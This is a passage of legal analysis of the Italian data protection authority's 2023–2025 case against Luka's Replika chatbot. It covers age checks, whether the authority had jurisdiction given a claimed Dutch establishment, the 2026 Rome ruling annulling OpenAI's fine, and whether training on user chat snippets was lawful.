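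A week later, in its letter of 31 March asking the Garante to lift the order, Luka presented the same policy as a safety measure, saying it had restricted sexual conversations to users who were active on 1 February 2023. Both descriptions are accurate, but the letter, as the Garante summarises it, does not mention that Luka had just reopened a feature it had closed to everyone.

The cut-off made little sense as a protection for children. It sorted users by when they had joined, and the Garante found that nobody had asked the earlier users their age when they signed up. A fifteen-year-old who had signed up in January and paid for a subscription could perhaps have a sexual conversation, while a forty-year-old who signed up in April could not.

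Luka went further for Italy in its letter of 14 June 2023. It promised to end sexual conversations for users there and proposed two versions of Replika, a free one and a paid one with romantic but not sexual content. It argued that the payment card needed for the romantic version would be an additional age check. A card check is better than a typed date of birth, but teenagers can have their own cards or borrow a parent's, and the free version would not need one.

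Eight days later, the Garante set its six conditions. None of them limited sexual or romantic conversation, although unsuitable replies to children had been one reason for the closure. The board may have thought it easier to regulate who used the chatbot than what the chatbot said. Luka's promise to remove sexual content in Italy therefore remained voluntary, and the April 2025 decision contains no test of whether the company kept it.

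### The deadlines of 2025

In April 2025, the Garante gave Luka thirty days from notification to correct the privacy policy and the age checks, and sixty days to report what it had done. Luka could face another fine if it failed to report. The date of notification is not public, but if Luka received the decision by 19 May 2025, when the Garante announced it, both deadlines had passed by late July.

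There is no public sign of whether Luka complied. Insurance Journal reported that the company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment on the fine. In the press summary of its *Relazione sull’attività 2025*, published in July 2026, the Garante listed "relational" AI, which includes companion chatbots, among the fields of its most important interventions. That listing does not show whether a child in Italy can still change a date of birth in Replika and keep the account.

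## Unsettled disputes: who may judge Replika, and was its training lawful?

In its letter of May 2023, Luka objected that its only establishment in the European Union was in the Netherlands, which would make the Garante the wrong authority to judge it. The Garante rejected this for lack of evidence. The objection could undo the whole April 2025 decision, including the fine and the orders about age checks. A later court ruling about OpenAI has made it more useful to Luka, if the company can supply the proof.

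### The Dutch establishment

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop (Article 56), the lead supervisor of a company that operates across borders is the authority of the member state where the company has its main or only EU establishment. Authorities in other member states can object to the lead supervisor's draft decisions but normally cannot fine the company themselves. The one-stop-shop does not apply to a company with no EU establishment. Each national authority can act against such a company on its own territory, so Luka could in principle face a separate case in every member state.

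Luka told the Garante that it had "a group of employees located in the Netherlands", some of whom made decisions about the product and the language model. It said these employees took part in decisions about Replika worldwide, including those affecting its small share of users in Italy.

The Garante replied that Luka had proved none of this. Luka had not named a Dutch company or given its registered office, so the Garante could not ask the Dutch authority to check. Luka had also sent no articles of association or trade register entry. None of its privacy policies mentioned the Netherlands, and in its terms of service Luka described itself as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco.

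The GDPR defines an establishment more broadly than the Garante's focus on company papers suggested. It covers any real activity through stable arrangements, whatever the legal form, so a permanent office with staff could count even without a Dutch subsidiary. Luka could have sent a lease or employment contracts to show that such an office existed, but it did not.

Luka also seems to contradict itself in its letter. Article 27 generally requires a company with no EU establishment to appoint a representative in the Union, and Luka said it had not done so because it had an establishment. Yet by the Garante's account, Luka also argued that the establishment criterion did not apply when it explained why it made no data transfers to the United States. The Garante did not use this contradiction or charge Luka with failing to appoint a representative, although that charge would have followed from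 its finding that Luka had no EU establishment.

### Was Replika directed at Italy?

Because Luka had no establishment in the EU, the GDPR applied to it only if it met one of the tests in Article 3(2). The Garante chose the test of offering goods or services to people in the Union. EDPB guidelines require signs that the company intended to offer them there. In a case about businesses that advertise online, the Court of Justice listed some of these signs, including the international nature of the activity and advertising aimed at a particular country.

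The Garante then relied on a single piece of evidence, Luka's letter of 3 March 2023 reporting that it had blocked access from Italy. The board called this clear proof, but the letter shows only that people in Italy could use Replika before the block and that Luka could tell where they were. A company can block a country whose customers it never sought, especially when a regulator orders it to. Under the GDPR's preamble, a website's mere accessibility does not show an intention to serve the people who can reach it.

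The Garante had better evidence in its file. Luka had acknowledged having users in Italy. In its privacy policy, it warned users that American privacy law might protect them less than their own country's law, and it described a right that the board recognised as Article 22 of the GDPR. A company that expected only American customers would have had little reason to write either passage. However, the lack of an Italian version of the policy, which the Garante treated as a breach, is also Luka's best argument that it had not sought Italian users.

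Article 3(2) also covers companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the Union. Luka advertised Replika as a way for users to track their mood, so the Garante could have argued this ground too, but it did not.

The weak evidence may not matter much in court, because Luka accepted that the GDPR applied to it when it claimed to have an establishment in the Netherlands. It disputed only which authority should enforce the regulation.

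### The OpenAI ruling

On 18 March 2026, Judge Damiana Colla of the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's €15 million fine on OpenAI. Her judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), depends on the order of events. OpenAI set up an Irish company in March 2023, and the Garante notified OpenAI of the alleged breaches in January 2024. The Irish authority formally recognised the company as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, and the Garante imposed the fine that November.

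OpenAI argued that the Garante should have sent the case to Ireland in February. The Garante replied that it had kept only the breaches that had ended by then, and had sent Ireland the material on the continuing ones.

Colla sided with OpenAI. She relied on the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019, which she treated as authoritative although it is not binding. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, quotes the English wording: creating a main establishment during proceedings "will allow the controller to benefit from the one-stop-shop". The pending case then moves to the new lead authority, unless there is already a final decision.

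The Garante pointed out that the EDPB had described its opinion as concerned "mainly" with continuing breaches. Colla answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that if competence depended on the type of breach, it would become uncertain, because a court would have to examine the merits before deciding which authority could act. Since this ground was enough to annul the decision, she did not rule on OpenAI's other nine grounds or decide whether the company had broken the rules.

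Christakis and Monga, of the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble, criticise the ruling in *Establish, Then Escape?*. They argue that taking the case away from Italy does not give Ireland power over it. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in the EU, and the conduct had ended before OpenAI had one, so perhaps no authority could punish it. They give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately. If DeepSeek opened an EU office and had it recognised a month before the first fine, all those cases would fail. They suggest that the Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

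They are right that Colla did not explain where the Irish authority would get its power over past conduct, beyond the EDPB's assumption that a new lead authority continues the case. But they go too far in claiming that she erased the distinction between finished and continuing breaches "without examining it", because she gave several reasons for rejecting it.

The trade publication PPC Land took up their criticism under the title *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The ruling gives other companies under investigation a reason to open an EU office quickly, but OpenAI is a poor example of gaming because it founded its Irish company six days before the Garante banned ChatGPT and ten months before the formal charges.

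It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that when the ruling came out, the Garante had not yet seen the judge's reasons and could not say what it would do. The Garante said it had removed the OpenAI decision from its website temporarily, which suggests it had not given up on the case.

### What Luka would have to prove

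The ruling helps Luka only if it can prove that it had an establishment in the Netherlands before the Garante's final decision of 10 April 2025. This means a real and stable presence that had a part in decisions about users' data. On Colla's reasoning, the office need not have existed in February 2023. OpenAI could produce the Irish authority's formal recognition. A similar letter from the Dutch authority would be Luka's best evidence, but there is no public sign that Luka has one.

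With that proof, Luka would have a strong case. The Garante's annual report, *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), describes Luka's breaches as completed by 2 February 2023. The Garante used the same argument to keep the OpenAI case, and lost. Its orders to correct the privacy policy and age checks would be even easier to challenge, because they concern Replika as it was in 2025. The Garante itself distinguishes completed breaches from continuing ones, which belong to the Dutch authority if the company has a Dutch establishment.

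The emergency order of February 2023 would be safer. Article 66 lets an authority take urgent measures on its own territory even when another is the lead authority, and Colla listed it among the exceptions to the one-stop-shop. But such measures can last only three months, and the order had been in force for more than four when the Garante suspended it.

Luka might also try an argument that does not depend on having a Dutch office. Near the end of the judgment, Colla cites two rulings of Italy's Court of Cassation that tie the Garante's power over foreign businesses to a company or stable organisation in Italy, and Luka has no known Italian office. Read literally, the passage would prevent the Garante from penalising any foreign company without such a presence. Colla very probably did not mean this, because she also held that the Garante had lawfully opened its case against OpenAI, which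 had no organisation in Italy either. As the decision of a first-instance judge, her ruling does not bind the court that hears Luka's challenge.

### Luka's own challenge

Luka's fine, like OpenAI's, was a GDPR fine on a generative AI service, and the Garante had reported no annulment of it by mid-2026. Commentary on the OpenAI ruling can nevertheless give the impression that no such fine is left. *Establish, Then Escape?* describes OpenAI's as the only GDPR fine on a generative AI launch, and the Cross-Border Data Forum's headline reads "One Fine, Zero Survivors".

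The claim is defensible if "launch" means a product's release, because Luka launched Replika in 2017 and the Garante judged it as it stood more than five years later. The Cross-Border Data Forum also makes a broader claim, that no other final enforcement action concerned the period when generative AI reached the public. This is harder to defend, because the Garante assessed Replika as of 2 February 2023, which falls within the Forum's own dates for ChatGPT's launch period, November 2022 to March 2023.

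The Garante's decision directs appeals to the court where the controller resides, which leaves unclear where Luka, a San Francisco company, should file. OpenAI, also American, sued in Rome, and Luka probably did the same.

In its annual report, the Garante writes that the appeal against the Replika decision came with a request to suspend that decision. But the Garante may have confused this case with OpenAI's. The same entry describes the decision as discussing people who do not use the service and the company's earlier research papers. The published Replika decision discusses neither, and both fit OpenAI, which began as a research organisation. The notice on the Garante's website confirms the appeal but does not mention a request to suspend the decision.

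It is unclear whether Luka has had to pay the fine. A judge suspended OpenAI's fine on condition that the company guaranteed the full €15 million, but the notice about Luka covers only the penalty of publication. The Garante's annual report, presented on 2 July 2026, gives no outcome for Luka, and no later ruling has been found.

### How Luka says it uses chats for training

The dispute over training concerns what Luka does with conversations after Replika has replied. In its May 2023 letter, Luka told the Garante that it used material from chats to fine-tune its language model, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. The material includes users' reactions to individual replies, such as "like", "funny", "meaningless" or "offensive", and their ratings of whole conversations as happy, neutral or sad. It also includes short excerpts from conversations, which give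 the reactions and ratings some context.

Automated tools send this material to Luka's servers as people chat. Luka then removes identifiers such as names, addresses, email addresses and telephone numbers, and shuffles the snippets. It labels them and uses them to evaluate the model, look for patterns and develop filters against inappropriate replies. Luka said people also review the model and filters, but it is unclear from the Garante's summary whether they read users' snippets.

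Luka told the Garante that it used no personal data for this work, but also that it relied on legitimate interest. These statements seem to conflict, because a company needs no legal basis to use anonymous data. They are consistent if legitimate interest covers the first stage, when Luka takes snippets from personal chats and cleans them. The later stages would then fall outside the GDPR if the cleaned snippets are anonymous.

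### Why removing names may not be enough

Under the GDPR, data is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. Suppose a user tells Replika that she is the only midwife on a small island and has started drinking at work. The message contains no name, address or number, but anyone who knows the island could work out who wrote it. Shuffling gives her some protection by separating the message from her others, but it does not change what the message says.

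Luka could identify her more easily. While it still had the original conversation, it could find her account by searching its database for the same words. Luka told the Garante only that it kept chats long enough for conversations to continue smoothly, and gave no fixed period. At least some snippets were therefore probably still personal data for Luka. Very short ones might be harmless, but the Garante's summary gives no typical length.

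The trained model can raise the same problem, because language models sometimes memorise unusual passages and repeat them. The EDPB addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, which the Cross-Border Data Forum describes as the first Europe-wide framework on AI training and data protection. Under the opinion, a developer that claims its model is anonymous must show that it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into the model, or extract that data by querying it. Luka could support such a claim with records of tests that tried to make the model reproduce users' messages, but it does not appear to have published any.

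### Could Luka rely on legitimate interest?

If the snippets were personal data, Luka would have to pass the three-part test that was missing from its impact assessment. The EDPB's opinion explains how the test's parts (interest, necessity and balance) apply to AI. The interest must be real and clearly stated, and the company must not be able to pursue it in a less intrusive way.

Luka should easily show a legitimate interest, since the EDPB gives a conversational agent that assists users as an example of one. It is less certain that training on users' chats was necessary, because Luka already used open-source datasets to make its models safer and could have asked users to volunteer their chats. Luka could reply that neither source would show how ordinary users react to a companion they have known for months. That argument is reasonable, but Luka would have to support it.

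The balancing test is the hardest for Luka. The EDPB considers what people could reasonably expect, given their relationship with the company and the setting in which it collected their data. Luka invited people to confide in Replika as a friend or partner, and its privacy policy before the February 2023 order did not state that Luka might train a model on their words. Users also wrote about other people, who had no dealings with Luka. Luka knew this, because its policy had a section called "People mentioned in the chat".

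In Luka's favour, the company used only parts of conversations, removed obvious identifiers, and said that it did not use chats for advertising and that users could object to any processing the service did not need. That right is less useful to someone who learns about the training only afterwards, because Luka cannot easily remove the effect of one person's messages from a trained model.

Using snippets about a user's health or sex life also requires an exception under Article 9, even if the balancing test succeeds. The Garante dropped that article from the first case but could raise it again.

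### The second inquiry

The Garante reserved these questions, and whether contract covers ordinary conversations, for the inquiry it announced in May 2025. It asked Luka to explain how personal data was processed over the whole life of the model, including what kinds of data Luka used, how it had assessed the risks, and how it protected the data during development and training. The Garante also asked whether Luka had anonymised the data or only pseudonymised it, by replacing identifiers in a way that someone with additional information can reverse.

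The Garante has not announced an end to the inquiry, and the entry on Replika in its annual report gives no result.

An adverse finding could harm Luka more than the first fine did. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, unlawful training can make the later use of a model unlawful too, unless the model is anonymous. The opinion lists possible remedies, up to deleting the model.

The Dutch claim could also determine which authority finishes the inquiry. Luka said its employees in the Netherlands took part in decisions about developing the language model, so the claim is more relevant to training than to age checks in Italy. If Luka can prove it before the Garante reaches a decision, the Rome ruling would require the Garante to hand the case to the Dutch authority. The Garante's own practice would require the same for any continuing breach.
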